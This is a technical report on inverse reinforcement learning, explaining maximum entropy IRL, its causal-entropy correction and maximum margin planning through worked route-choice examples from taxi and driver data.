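# Evaluating learned reward models by calibrated prediction of human trajectories

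## Background: learning a reward from behaviour and testing it by prediction

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person wants from a record of what they did. IRL represents those wants as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step according to how desirable it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, trace IRL to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out for the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. The rewards in this report are learned from what people did, whereas the reward models used to train chatbots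 are learned from people's ratings of outputs.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) divides the uses of a learned reward into two kinds. The first is giving an expert's preferences to a machine. For example, one group learned a helicopter pilot's trade-offs over 24 features and used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. The second is predicting what the person will do next. In both cases, someone has to judge the learned reward without having the true reward to compare it with.

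### One driver, one trip

A modeller can treat a driver's trip across town as a sequence of choices about which road to take next. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a sequence using the states the driver can be in, the actions available in each state, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the driver got there.

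Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an MDP of this kind for the roads around Pittsburgh. Its states are over 300,000 road segments, and its actions are about 900,000 moves from one segment to the next. The moves are deterministic, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the street to the left. The destination is a state where the trip ends and cost stops building up. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, and people who model routes tend to find it more natural. Each destination makes a slightly different MDP, but the group assumed that a driver's tastes are the same for every destination, so they could learn one reward from thousands of different trips. The full sequence of states and actions on one trip is its trajectory, or path.

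The reward attaches mainly to features, which are measured properties of a step such as its length on a highway or whether it involves a left turn. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the same taxi data, print the feature counts for one example: 3.3 miles of highway, 2.0 miles of major streets and 0.3 miles of local streets, with one hard left turn, three soft lefts and five soft rights. The same 5.6 miles then appear again sorted by speed, and once more by number of lanes. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of these counts:

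$$\text{reward}(\zeta) \;=\; \theta^\top f_\zeta \;=\; \sum_{s \in \zeta} \theta^\top f_s$$

Here $\zeta$ is the path, $f_s$ lists the features of one step, $f_\zeta$ lists their totals over the whole path, and $\theta$ lists the weights, one for each feature. Researchers call this a linear reward. It is a strong simplification because two routes with the same totals get the same reward, even if one is much more unpleasant to drive because all its left turns fall within half a mile.

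A learned reward can apply to situations that the expert's demonstrations did not cover. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) compare two robots learning to cross a city from an expert's routes. One copies actions, so it learns to turn right at a particular intersection but has no guidance at intersections the expert never visited. The other learns that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can apply that preference anywhere it knows the speed limits and stop signs.

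### Many rewards fit the same route

A demonstration is a recorded human path used for learning. The inverse problem is to find weights that explain a set of demonstrations. Even a toy example shows the difficulty with this.

Suppose a driver can take route A, with four miles of highway and one hard left turn, or route B, with three miles of local streets and no hard turns. Let the penalty be 1 for a highway mile and 2 for a local mile. Route B then has a total penalty of 6, and route A has 4 plus the penalty for the left turn. If the driver takes B, and drivers always take the route with the lowest total penalty, the penalty for the left turn must be at least 2, but it could be 3 or 300. The penalties for the miles were guesses too, and the driver's choice is consistent with any set of penalties in which three local miles total no more than four highway miles and a left turn. Multiplying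 all the penalties by ten doesn't change the driver's choice, and if they are all zero, B ties with every other route for the lowest total.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, because a large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering a person's exact weights an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer, and they give the same all-zero example. Observing more trips helps somewhat. If the driver accepts a hard left somewhere else to save a mile, that limits how large the penalty for the turn can be. But if the only requirement is that the demonstrated paths be optimal, no number of trips can rule out the all-zero reward or distinguish a reward from the same reward multiplied by ten. Every method therefore needs another principle for choosing among the rewards that fit.

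Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about how the person plans. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, point out that several pairs of reward and planning process can generate the same behaviour. For example, a driver who hates left turns and a driver who doesn't look far enough ahead to see the better route can follow the same path. Researchers usually assume that people consider the whole trip ahead, which is not obviously true.

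### Why prediction became the test

A reward learned from human behaviour cannot be checked against the real one, because human reward functions "are never directly observed", as Steinhardt and Evans put it in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL.

In a simulation, the researcher can write the true reward, generate behaviour from it and see what the method recovers. Arora and Doshi explain that the numerical distance between the two rewards is a poor measure of success, because rewards that differ only in scale produce the same best behaviour, while rewards that differ in only a few places can produce very different behaviour. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Counting the states in which the learned and true policies choose the same action can also mislead, because one wrong action at a crucial point may ruin the task but hardly change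 the count. Arora and Doshi recommend inverse learning error, which is the gap between the two policies' values under the true reward. This works well in simulation but can't be used for a taxi driver, whose true reward is unknown.

Ziebart's group asked taxi drivers how strongly different factors influenced their route choice. The drivers rated accidents at 4.50 out of 5, construction at 4.42 and weather at 3.62. Ratings like these helped the group decide which features to include. But the weights of a reward function represent how drivers trade one feature against another, such as a snowy hill against ten minutes' delay, and the ratings don't provide that. The group wrote in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* that the quality of a route recommendation is hard to assess. They instead tested predictions of the driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination given the first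 part of a route.

Such predictions are useful evidence only on data the model has not seen. A model with enough features can reproduce every route in its training set without learning anything that helps it predict new trips. Ziebart and colleagues risked this kind of overfitting because they gave every road segment its own feature, in addition to the shared ones, to capture whatever the map data left out. To limit it, they penalised large weights. They trained on 80% of the routes and tested on the other 20%. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the model had only 22 path features, the group instead trained on a fifth of the trips and tested on the remaining 7,403.

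The data a researcher holds out determine what kind of generalisation the test measures. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 ships in the Canadian Arctic. They kept every ship in the main test set out of training, so they tested predictions for new ships. Kim and colleagues held out 8 of the 40 street layouts in a simulated road-crossing game, which tests predictions for known people on new layouts. A model's score on one of these tests is little evidence of how it would do on the other.

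A held-out test also checks the reward and the planning assumption together, so a good score does not show how much each contributed. When Kim and colleagues replaced the usual long-range planner with one whose foresight varied from moment to moment, the share of 52 players' moves that the model predicted correctly rose from 0.549 to 0.647, but the learned reward was still consistent with the one from the standard method. Prediction became the usual test because researchers can use it with real people, even though it does not separately test whether the learned reward is correct, which is what they most want to know.

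### Drivers disagree

Even a perfect reward model would not predict every trip, since people choose different routes for the same trip. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* surveyed 21 college students who drove regularly in the city. Each student saw four maps with familiar endpoints and several marked routes, and picked a favourite route under six conditions, including morning rush hour, midnight and just after snow.

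The map the students knew best had seven routes, and at most 8 of the 21 students (38%) preferred the same one under any condition. Only 6 students kept to one route under all six conditions, while 11 switched between two and 4 used three. Among commercial route planners, Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint both recommended a route that at most two students preferred under any condition, MapQuest recommended another unpopular one, and Yahoo! Maps recommended the students' favourite.

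This was a small survey, and the paper shows the map with the most disagreement, so 38% is closer to a worst case than an average. The students were also picking lines on paper, but drivers on real roads are hard to predict too. The same paper cites an earlier finding that only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest, as judged by a commercial planner. The original source is *Trip Router with Individualized Preferences (TRIP)* (Letchner, Krumm and Horvitz, 2006), which recorded Seattle-area drivers by GPS for two weeks each and counted a match when two routes shared 95% of their distance. It reports that 30% of trips followed the route from a conventional planner, while 34.5% followed the fastest route according to road speeds estimated from the GPS records themselves. On either measure, the fastest route failed to predict most trips. The same was true in the larger dataset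 of Barnes and colleagues, where the route with the shortest predicted time exactly matched only about 40% of car trips, even though those drivers had navigation running at the time.

Some of the variation comes from taste. Of the 21 students, 8 liked exploring unfamiliar areas and 9 disliked it. Some comes from circumstance, which a model can partly capture with features that apply only at rush hour or only at weekends. Some comes from ignorance, because a driver may take the slow road without knowing about the fast one. Letchner and colleagues assumed that their drivers were making informed choices, but admitted that their data could not distinguish routes taken out of preference from those taken out of ignorance. Any variation the features fail to capture appears as noise, and the methods differ in how they handle it.

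### One best plan, or a probability for each

One family of methods returns a single best plan. Its main representative is maximum margin planning (MMP), which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006. MMP looks for a reward under which each demonstrated path scores higher than the alternatives by a clear margin. This requirement rules out the all-zero reward, under which all paths score the same. Training only requires calling an ordinary route planner repeatedly, so it takes comparatively little compute. For a new trip, the planner returns only the highest-scoring route, so the prediction is either right or wrong, depending on whether the driver takes that route. The output doesn't distinguish routes that scored almost as high from routes that scored far lower. Ziebart and colleagues describe MMP as able to predict new paths but unable to give the probability of a path. When Barnes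 and colleagues compared methods on Google's data, they reported a likelihood for every probabilistic method and none for the margin methods.

The other family returns a distribution over plans. In maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt), the method of the two Pittsburgh papers, every path to the destination gets a probability that rises with its reward, and paths with equal reward get equal probability. The all-zero reward no longer fits trivially, because it would spread the driver's trips evenly over every possible path, including absurd detours, and drivers don't behave like that. A distribution can also describe people who choose different routes. On the students' map in the morning rush hour, a best-plan model could at best name the favourite and be wrong about 13 people out of 21. A distribution could give the favourite 38%, the next two routes 24% and 19%, and the others the remainder, which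 would accurately describe the whole group. Ziebart and colleagues pursued this more modest goal of putting as much probability as possible on the routes drivers prefer. Barnes and colleagues found that the probabilistic methods were more robust but needed far more computation than a planner that finds only the best path, because the model has to account for all the paths the driver did not take.

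## From a reward to a probability for every path

MaxEnt combines one requirement with a rule for breaking ties. The requirement is that trips drawn from the model have the same average feature counts as the trips people actually took. If the taxi drivers averaged 0.8 hard left turns per trip, the model's trips must average 0.8 as well:

$$\sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta \;=\; \tilde f$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the average feature count in the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues took this requirement from Abbeel and Ng. Because the reward is linear, a model that matches the drivers' average counts also matches their average reward, whatever the drivers' true weights are.

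Many models meet the requirement, though. Suppose three routes have zero, one and two left turns, and drivers average one left turn per trip. A model matches that average if it sends everyone along the one-turn route, splits drivers evenly between the other two, or sends a third of drivers along each route. To choose among such models, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy, $-\sum P \log P$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 for the model with one route, 0.69 for the even split between two and 1.10 for the even split among three, so the principle selects the three-way split, which has the highest entropy. Each of the other two models contains a preference for or against the one-turn route that the average turn count doesn't support.

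The general solution takes a few lines. Attach multipliers $\theta$ to the feature constraints and a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero:

$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta^\top f_\zeta + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $P(\zeta)$ gives

$$P(\zeta) \;=\; \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) \;=\; \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta^\top f_{\zeta'}}$$

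A path's probability is the exponential of its reward, divided by the partition function $Z$. This function is the sum of those exponentials over every allowed path, so the probabilities add up to one.

This derivation introduced the weights as multipliers that enforce the feature matching, and it did not assume that drivers maximise anything. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it only "(somewhat)" justified to read the multipliers as reward weights. The justification they give is that the equations for the resulting policy closely resemble those of ordinary planning.

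### Three routes to work

Suppose a driver can get to work by River Road, with a reward of $-1$, by Market Street, with a reward of $-1.5$, or by the ring road, with a reward of $-3$. The exponentials of these rewards are $e^{-1} = 0.368$, $e^{-1.5} = 0.223$ and $e^{-3} = 0.050$. They sum to $Z = 0.641$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the probability of each route. The last column gives the probabilities when every reward is doubled.

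| Route | Cost | Probability | Probability with costs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Road | 1 | 0.574 | 0.721 |
| Market Street | 1.5 | 0.348 | 0.265 |
| Ring road | 3 | 0.078 | 0.013 |

River Road is the best route in both cases, so a method that returns only the best route makes the same prediction for both sets of costs. MaxEnt makes different predictions, and we can use records of many trips to check which is closer to the truth. The scale of the reward now has observable consequences, which removes one ambiguity of the inverse problem. Adding the same amount to the cost of all three routes still doesn't change the predictions, because it cancels when we divide by $Z$.

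Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature, a number that divides all rewards before exponentiation. River Road's probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls towards zero, and all three probabilities approach one third as it rises. The basic MaxEnt formula has no separate temperature, so the overall size of the weights controls how evenly probability is spread across the paths.

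Transport researchers reach this formula from a different starting point. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) describes their standard model, the recursive logit, in which each traveller takes the road with the highest utility, but that utility includes a random term that the modeller cannot see. If the random terms follow a bell-like distribution called the type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are again exponentials divided by a sum, and the scale of the random term acts as the temperature. So a probability of 0.348 for Market Street can describe either the modeller's ignorance or a driver who has private reasons for taking it on about a third of mornings, and the predictions are the same in both cases.

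### Fitting the weights

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the values of the weights. To find them, researchers maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, meaning the probability that the model assigns to the trips people took. For trips between one origin and one destination, the average log-probability is

$$L(\theta) \;=\; \theta^\top \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$$

The derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own expected feature count, so the gradient is the observed count minus the expected count:

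$$\nabla L(\theta) \;=\; \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta$$

The gradient is zero when the two counts are equal, which is the matching requirement. Maximising the likelihood of the exponential model therefore gives the same answer as maximising entropy under that requirement.

For example, suppose River Road and Market Street both begin with the same bridge, which has its own weight. Under the model, the expected number of bridge crossings per trip is 0.574 + 0.348 = 0.922. If drivers cross the bridge on only 80% of trips, the gradient for its weight is 0.800 − 0.922 = −0.122, so each step of the fit lowers the weight. The fit stops once the weight has fallen by about 1.09. River Road then has probability 0.498, Market Street 0.302 and the ring road 0.200. The ratio of River Road's probability to Market Street's has not changed, because both routes include the bridge.

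$L$ is a concave function of the weights, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak. This depends on the reward being a weighted sum of features. Researchers can still maximise the likelihood when the reward is a neural network. Gleave and Toyer point out that the maximum-entropy justification then no longer applies, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

Ziebart and colleagues note that penalizing large weights in this derivation amounts to matching the feature averages only approximately, which makes sense when the averages come from a limited number of trips. The bound on the error in those averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

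### Computing the partition function without listing paths

A street grid 20 blocks wide and 20 blocks tall has about 138 billion shortest routes between opposite corners, and many more with detours, which is too many to list in practice. But the sum over paths can be built up one intersection at a time, and the grid has only 441 intersections.

The algorithm uses the fact that every path from a state consists of one step followed by a path from the next state. The partition function for paths that start at state $s$ is therefore

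$$Z(s) \;=\; \sum_{a} e^{\text{reward}(s,a)}\, Z(s')$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $Z = 1$ at the destination. The backward pass applies this equation from the destination outwards.

In the example, suppose the bridge has a cost of 0.5, the rest of River Road 0.5 and the rest of Market Street 1. At the far end of the bridge, $Z = e^{-0.5} + e^{-1} = 0.974$. At home, $Z = e^{-0.5} \times 0.974 + e^{-3} = 0.641$, the same total as before. An action's probability is its term divided by the sum. The driver takes the bridge with probability 0.591/0.641 = 0.922, and after the bridge takes River Road with probability 0.607/0.974 = 0.622. Multiplying the two gives River Road's probability of 0.574.

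The forward pass then starts with probability 1 at the origin and distributes it along the roads according to these action probabilities, adding up the expected number of visits $D_s$ to each state $s$. For the bridge, this number is 0.922. The model's expected feature count, which is needed to compute the gradient, is $\sum_s D_s f_s$. One backward and one forward pass are therefore enough for a full gradient step.

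In logarithms, with $V(s) = \log Z(s)$, the backward pass becomes

$$V(s) \;=\; \log \sum_a \exp\big(\text{reward}(s,a) + V(s')\big)$$

Researchers call $V$ a soft value because its equation replaces the maximum in an ordinary route planner's equation with the logarithm of summed exponentials. At home, $V$ is $\log 0.641 = -0.445$, which is higher than the best route's reward of −1 because the other routes also contribute. Programmers prefer the logarithmic version because exponentials of large rewards or long paths can overflow. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) recommends subtracting the largest term before exponentiating, then adding it back.

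On a large network, the backward pass needs many rounds to spread the destination's value to every origin. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues reduced the number of rounds by setting each state's initial value to the reward of its best path to the destination, which a standard shortest-path search finds quickly. The sum over all paths can't be smaller than its largest term, so this initial value is closer to the answer than zero is.

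### Normalising over paths or at each junction

An older way to get probabilities from a reward is to apply the exponential separately at each junction. In this action-based model, the probability of a turn is proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the reward of the best route that begins with that turn. MaxEnt also gives a probability for each turn, but bases it on all the routes that follow the turn, not just the best one.

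Ziebart and colleagues show the effect with three routes of equal reward, two of which share their first stretch of road. MaxEnt gives each route one third. In the action-based model, each of the two turns at the first junction gets 50%, because the best routes after each turn are equally good. The separate route therefore gets 50%, and the two routes that share a start get 25% each. If those two meet again only at the destination, a driver making the return trip chooses among all three at one junction, and the model gives each one third. The probabilities change because the routes divide at a different place, even though the roads and the driver's preferences are the same.

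Researchers call this label bias, a term from work on models that label sequences such as sentences. Under action-based probabilities, routes are compared only with others that leave the same junction, so a route through many junctions with good alternatives loses probability at each one. The best route may not even be the most probable. Suppose the two routes with a shared start have a cost of 1 each and the separate route has a cost of 1.2. The action-based model gives the first two 27.5% each and the separate route 45%, while MaxEnt gives them 35.5%, 35.5% and 29%. With the original costs of 1, 1.5 and 3, the action-based model gives the ring road 11.9% instead of MaxEnt's 7.8%, because it doesn't count Market Street as a second good reason to cross the bridge.

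Both models can be computed with the same backward pass. If it starts from best-path values, as in the Google Maps work, one round produces the action-based probabilities, and repeating it until the values settle produces the MaxEnt probabilities. The action-based model takes less computation but is harder to fit reliably because its likelihood can have several peaks, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*.

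It's less obvious that equal probability for equal routes is always right. If two of the three routes differ by a single block, most people would call them one route with a small variation, but MaxEnt counts them separately and gives the pair two thirds of the trips. Drivers may also dislike junctions with many options. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) adds a term for this to the transport model, based on the logarithm of the number of roads leaving each junction. Branching then affects a route's probability through an assumption about drivers that the modeller can test against data, whereas in the action-based model it does so only because of how the probabilities are calculated.

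### When actions have uncertain results

On a road map, a turn determines where the car goes next. In many other problems, the result of an action also depends on chance. For these, the 2008 paper used an approximation that multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along that path.

The approximate formula can assign probabilities that no driver could achieve. Suppose a driver can take a detour with reward −2 or try a mountain pass with reward 0 when it is open and −100 when snow has blocked it, with even odds. The detour's weight is $e^{-2} = 0.135$, the open pass has weight 0.5, and the blocked pass has almost none. After normalisation, 79% of the probability falls on trips over an open pass. But drivers can't control the snow, so at most half of all trips could end that way, even if every driver tried the pass. Gleave and Toyer give a similar example,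 simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis. They explain that the formula treats an agent as if it could choose a lucky outcome by giving up a fixed amount of reward, here $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing which entropy to maximise. The entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action, given what the person knows when choosing it:

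$$H(A\,\|\,S) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log P(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1})\Big]$$

$S_{1:t}$ stands for the states up to time $t$ and $A_{1:t-1}$ for the actions before it. Maximising this quantity while matching feature counts gives a new recursion:

$$Q(s,a) = \text{reward}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad P(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

The expectation averages $V$, the logarithm of $Z$, over the possible next states, whereas the 2008 formula averages $Z$ itself. Because $Z$ is an exponential of $V$, its average depends mostly on the luckiest outcome. The new recursion gives $Q = -50$ for the mountain pass and $-2$ for the detour, so the probability of trying the pass is practically zero. The taxi models don't need this correction because the two methods coincide when outcomes are certain, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse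 Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes.

Snoswell and colleagues also found that when outcomes are random, the 2008 algorithm's forward pass doesn't compute the visit frequencies of the path formula it is meant to fit. Their proof uses a world where every action leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. The forward pass predicts equal visits to every state, while the path formula predicts more visits to states with high rewards. Nobody in such a world could influence where they go, so equal visits are realistic and the formula is wrong.

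They nevertheless derived the path formula rigorously, as the distribution closest to pure chance that still matches the feature counts, and wrote an exact algorithm for it. With 50 demonstrations on a 16-state grid with slippery ice, the exact algorithm gave those demonstrations a log-likelihood of −133, compared with −336 for the 2008 algorithm. Its inverse learning error was also lower, at 55 compared with 634. These results are evidence for computing the formula exactly rather than approximately, but they don't show whether the formula is better than maximum causal entropy.

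### A guarantee against the worst case

Maximum causal entropy also has a justification in terms of prediction. Imagine a forecaster who must give probabilities for a person's actions, and an adversary who then picks how the person really behaves, restricted to behaviour with the observed feature averages. The forecaster pays log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's theorem is that the maximum causal entropy distribution makes the worst expected loss as small as possible. It solves

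$$\inf_{P}\; \sup_{\tilde P}\; \Big(-\sum_{A,S} \tilde P(A,S)\, \log P(A\,\|\,S)\Big)$$

where $P$ is the forecast and $\tilde P$ the true behaviour. The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign. Without it, the forecaster would be trying to give the lowest possible probability to what people do. In the abstract of his thesis, Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describes the principle as one that "minimizes worst-case predictive log-loss", which confirms the sign.

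The theorem requires the forecaster to know the transition probabilities and the true feature averages. It also assumes that states become known one at a time and that each forecast uses only what is already known. The solution has the soft recursion's form only if some distribution can achieve the feature averages and the solution gives every action nonzero probability.

For a road network the proof is short. Under the MaxEnt distribution, the log loss on a path is $\log Z - \theta^\top f_\zeta$, so the expected loss is $\log Z - \theta^\top \tilde f$ for any behaviour with feature averages $\tilde f$, and the adversary can't increase it. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss when people follow the MaxEnt distribution, because the true probabilities give the lowest expected log loss.

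This guarantee is modest, because the smallest possible worst-case loss may still be large if the features carry little information about what people do. The guarantee also assumes exact averages, but in practice they are estimated from a sample.

The 2010 paper's experiments give some evidence that the change helps in practice. In one, three simulated agents chased and avoided each other on a four-by-four grid, where each move could fail by chance. After training on five sequences of 40 steps, maximum causal entropy predicted the agents' actions consistently better than averaging over future chance events as the 2008 paper did. The agents followed optimal plans with randomly chosen time horizons, so the data did not come from the model being tested. The simulation was small, though, with only six settings of the agents' abilities and goals.

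### Where the sum over paths breaks down

All of this depends on $Z$ being finite, which isn't guaranteed on a real road network. A driver can circle a block any number of times, so there are infinitely many paths to any destination. Loops don't make $Z$ infinite if their rewards are negative enough. A loop with a total reward of $-2$ multiplies a path's weight by $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, and going round twice multiplies it by about 0.018.

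But the number of paths also grows with their length. The Pittsburgh network has about three possible moves from each road segment. If every segment led to exactly three others, there would be roughly $3^n$ paths of $n$ segments, and if each segment had reward $-c$, each of those paths would have weight $e^{-cn}$. The sum of the weights over all paths then converges only if $c$ is greater than $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Below that level, the total weight of the paths of each length would grow with the length. The all-zero reward, where $c = 0$, therefore doesn't define a distribution here.

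Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that $Z$ can diverge even when every step has a negative reward, but say that the best-fitting weights give a finite $Z$ if all the demonstrated trips end. The search for those weights might still try others that make $Z$ diverge. A limit on path length always makes $Z$ finite. So does discounting, which shrinks later rewards more, but the discounted likelihood that Gleave and Toyer use for fitting isn't a normalised probability. For behaviour that never ends, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) replaces total entropy with entropy per step, in a setting with large populations of interacting agents.

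Normalising over a chosen set of candidate paths also avoids the infinite sum. The 2008 taxi experiment did this during training, using a fixed class of "reasonably good paths", which made the fit faster and limited the loops. But the choice of candidates affects every path's probability. If the ring road is left out, River Road's probability rises from 0.574 to 0.622 although no cost has changed, and a driver who takes the ring road has followed a path with probability zero. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) warn in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* that models of this kind can give biased estimates and inaccurate predictions, because nobody observes which paths a traveller considered. Path probabilities from two models are comparable only if both models normalise over the same set of paths.

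On the worldwide road network, with hundreds of millions of segments, even the backward pass takes a lot of computation. Barnes and colleagues split the map into regions with a separate reward model for each. They also introduced a method that uses soft probabilities for a chosen number of steps and then follows the single best path to the destination. The model therefore spreads probability only over the first steps of the remaining trip, and those steps determine the rest of the route.

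When researchers can't calculate $Z$, they can estimate it from samples. Guided cost learning, which Gleave and Toyer describe, draws paths from a simpler distribution $q$ and averages $e^{\text{reward}(\zeta)}/q(\zeta)$. It keeps adjusting $q$ by reinforcement learning to sample the paths that contribute most to $Z$. The estimate is accurate only if $q$ covers those paths. If $q$ never produced the ring road, the estimate of $Z$ would settle at 0.591 instead of 0.641, and both other routes would appear more probable than they are. The method's developers mixed an approximation of the demonstrated paths into $q$, which at least keeps those paths in the sum.

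For continuous motion the sum becomes an integral. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, modelled lane changes lasting seven seconds, with a speed and a steering rate for every tenth of a second. Each trajectory is therefore a point in a space of about 140 dimensions, and the integral over that space is intractable. They used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the reward near the demonstrated trajectory with a quadratic function and so turns the integral into that of a bell curve:

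$$\log P \;\approx\; \tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log|-H| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the reward at the demonstration, $H$ is its curvature and $d$ is the number of dimensions. A demonstration scores well if small changes to it can't improve the reward much (a small $g$) and would quickly make it worse (a strongly negative $H$). The calculation depends only on the reward's shape around the path the driver took. If the driver merged ahead of another car, braking and merging behind it may have been just as good, but that option adds nothing to the normaliser unless the quadratic happens to fit that far away.

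## What a maximum margin method returns and why it has no likelihood

Maximum margin planning (MMP) never computes the partition function, because each training step compares the path a person took with only one alternative. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) developed MMP in *Maximum Margin Planning* for robots that drive outdoors. The robot's planner needs a cost for every patch of ground, and engineers had been setting these costs by adjusting many parameters by hand until the robot drove sensibly. An engineer can usually point out a good route across a field much more easily than decide what cost to assign to a metre of tall grass.

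### A margin that grows with the difference

Let $c(\zeta) = w^\top f_\zeta$ be the cost of a path, where the weights $w$ are the reward weights with their signs reversed. For each demonstrated path $\tilde\zeta_i$, MMP imposes the condition

$$c(\tilde\zeta_i) \;\le\; c(\zeta) - m_i(\zeta) + \xi_i \qquad \text{for every path } \zeta$$

The margin $m_i(\zeta)$ measures how much $\zeta$ differs from the demonstrated path. The simplest choice counts the states on $\zeta$ that the person did not visit. A path that differs by one block then has to cost only slightly more than the demonstrated one, and a path through another part of town has to cost much more. The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which a demonstration falls short of its margin.

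This condition alone doesn't fix the scale of the costs. If the demonstrated path is cheaper by any amount at all, multiplying every cost by a large enough number produces any margin. MMP therefore prefers small weights, and minimises

$$\frac1N \sum_i \xi_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily large weights count against a solution.

There is one condition for every path, which is far too many to check. But if the path with the lowest value of $c(\zeta) - m_i(\zeta)$ meets its condition, all the others do too. The slack is therefore

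$$\xi_i \;=\; c(\tilde\zeta_i) \;-\; \min_{\zeta}\big[\,c(\zeta) - m_i(\zeta)\,\big]$$

An ordinary route planner can find this minimum, because the margin adds up along a path as the cost does. The programmer subtracts a little from the cost of every road segment the person did not use, then runs the planner with the altered costs.

### One training step

In the earlier example of three routes to work, River Road and Market Street share a bridge that costs 0.5. The rest of River Road costs 0.5 and the rest of Market Street costs 1, while the ring road costs 3. Suppose each stretch has its own weight and the driver took Market Street. River Road has one stretch that the driver did not use and the ring road has two, so their margins are 1 and 2.

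After subtracting the margins, River Road costs 0, the ring road 1 and Market Street still 1.5. The planner returns River Road, and the slack is 1.5. The update then makes the driver's path cheaper and the planner's path more expensive:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \alpha\big[\,f_{\tilde\zeta} - f_{\zeta^*} + \lambda w\,\big]$$

Here $\zeta^*$ is the planner's path on the altered map and $\alpha$ is the step size. The bridge is on both paths, so it cancels. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and without the $\lambda$ term, the rest of Market Street falls from 1 to 0.5 and the rest of River Road rises from 0.5 to 1.

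Market Street now has the lowest cost, at 1 against 1.5 for River Road, but the gap is only half the required margin, so the planner still returns River Road on the altered map. A second step of 0.25 brings Market Street to 0.75 and River Road to 1.75, which meets the margin exactly. The ring road also meets its margin, so only the $\lambda$ term would still change the weights.

The slack also limits how wrong the planner can be. Let $\hat\zeta$ be the path it returns on the unaltered map. The driver's path costs at least as much as $\hat\zeta$, so

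$$\xi_i \;\ge\; c(\tilde\zeta_i) - c(\hat\zeta) + m_i(\hat\zeta) \;\ge\; m_i(\hat\zeta)$$

If the margin counts unvisited segments, the number of wrong segments in the planner's route is at most the slack. Reducing the slack therefore lowers an upper bound on the planning error, which is what a robot's designer cares about.

### What MMP gains by using only a planner

*Learning to Search*, a longer account of the method and its extensions by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, stresses that the method works with any planner that finds the optimal path, including fast planners roboticists already have. This can greatly reduce computation, because in some problems the best answer is much easier to find than the partition function. In certain image models, for example, the best way to separate an object from its background can be found quickly, but computing the partition function is #P-complete, so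 a fast exact method is very unlikely to exist.

MMP also assumes less about people. Its developers call it "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function", meaning that the learned costs only have to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. They compare this with the choice in statistics between modelling how data arise and learning only to give the right answer.

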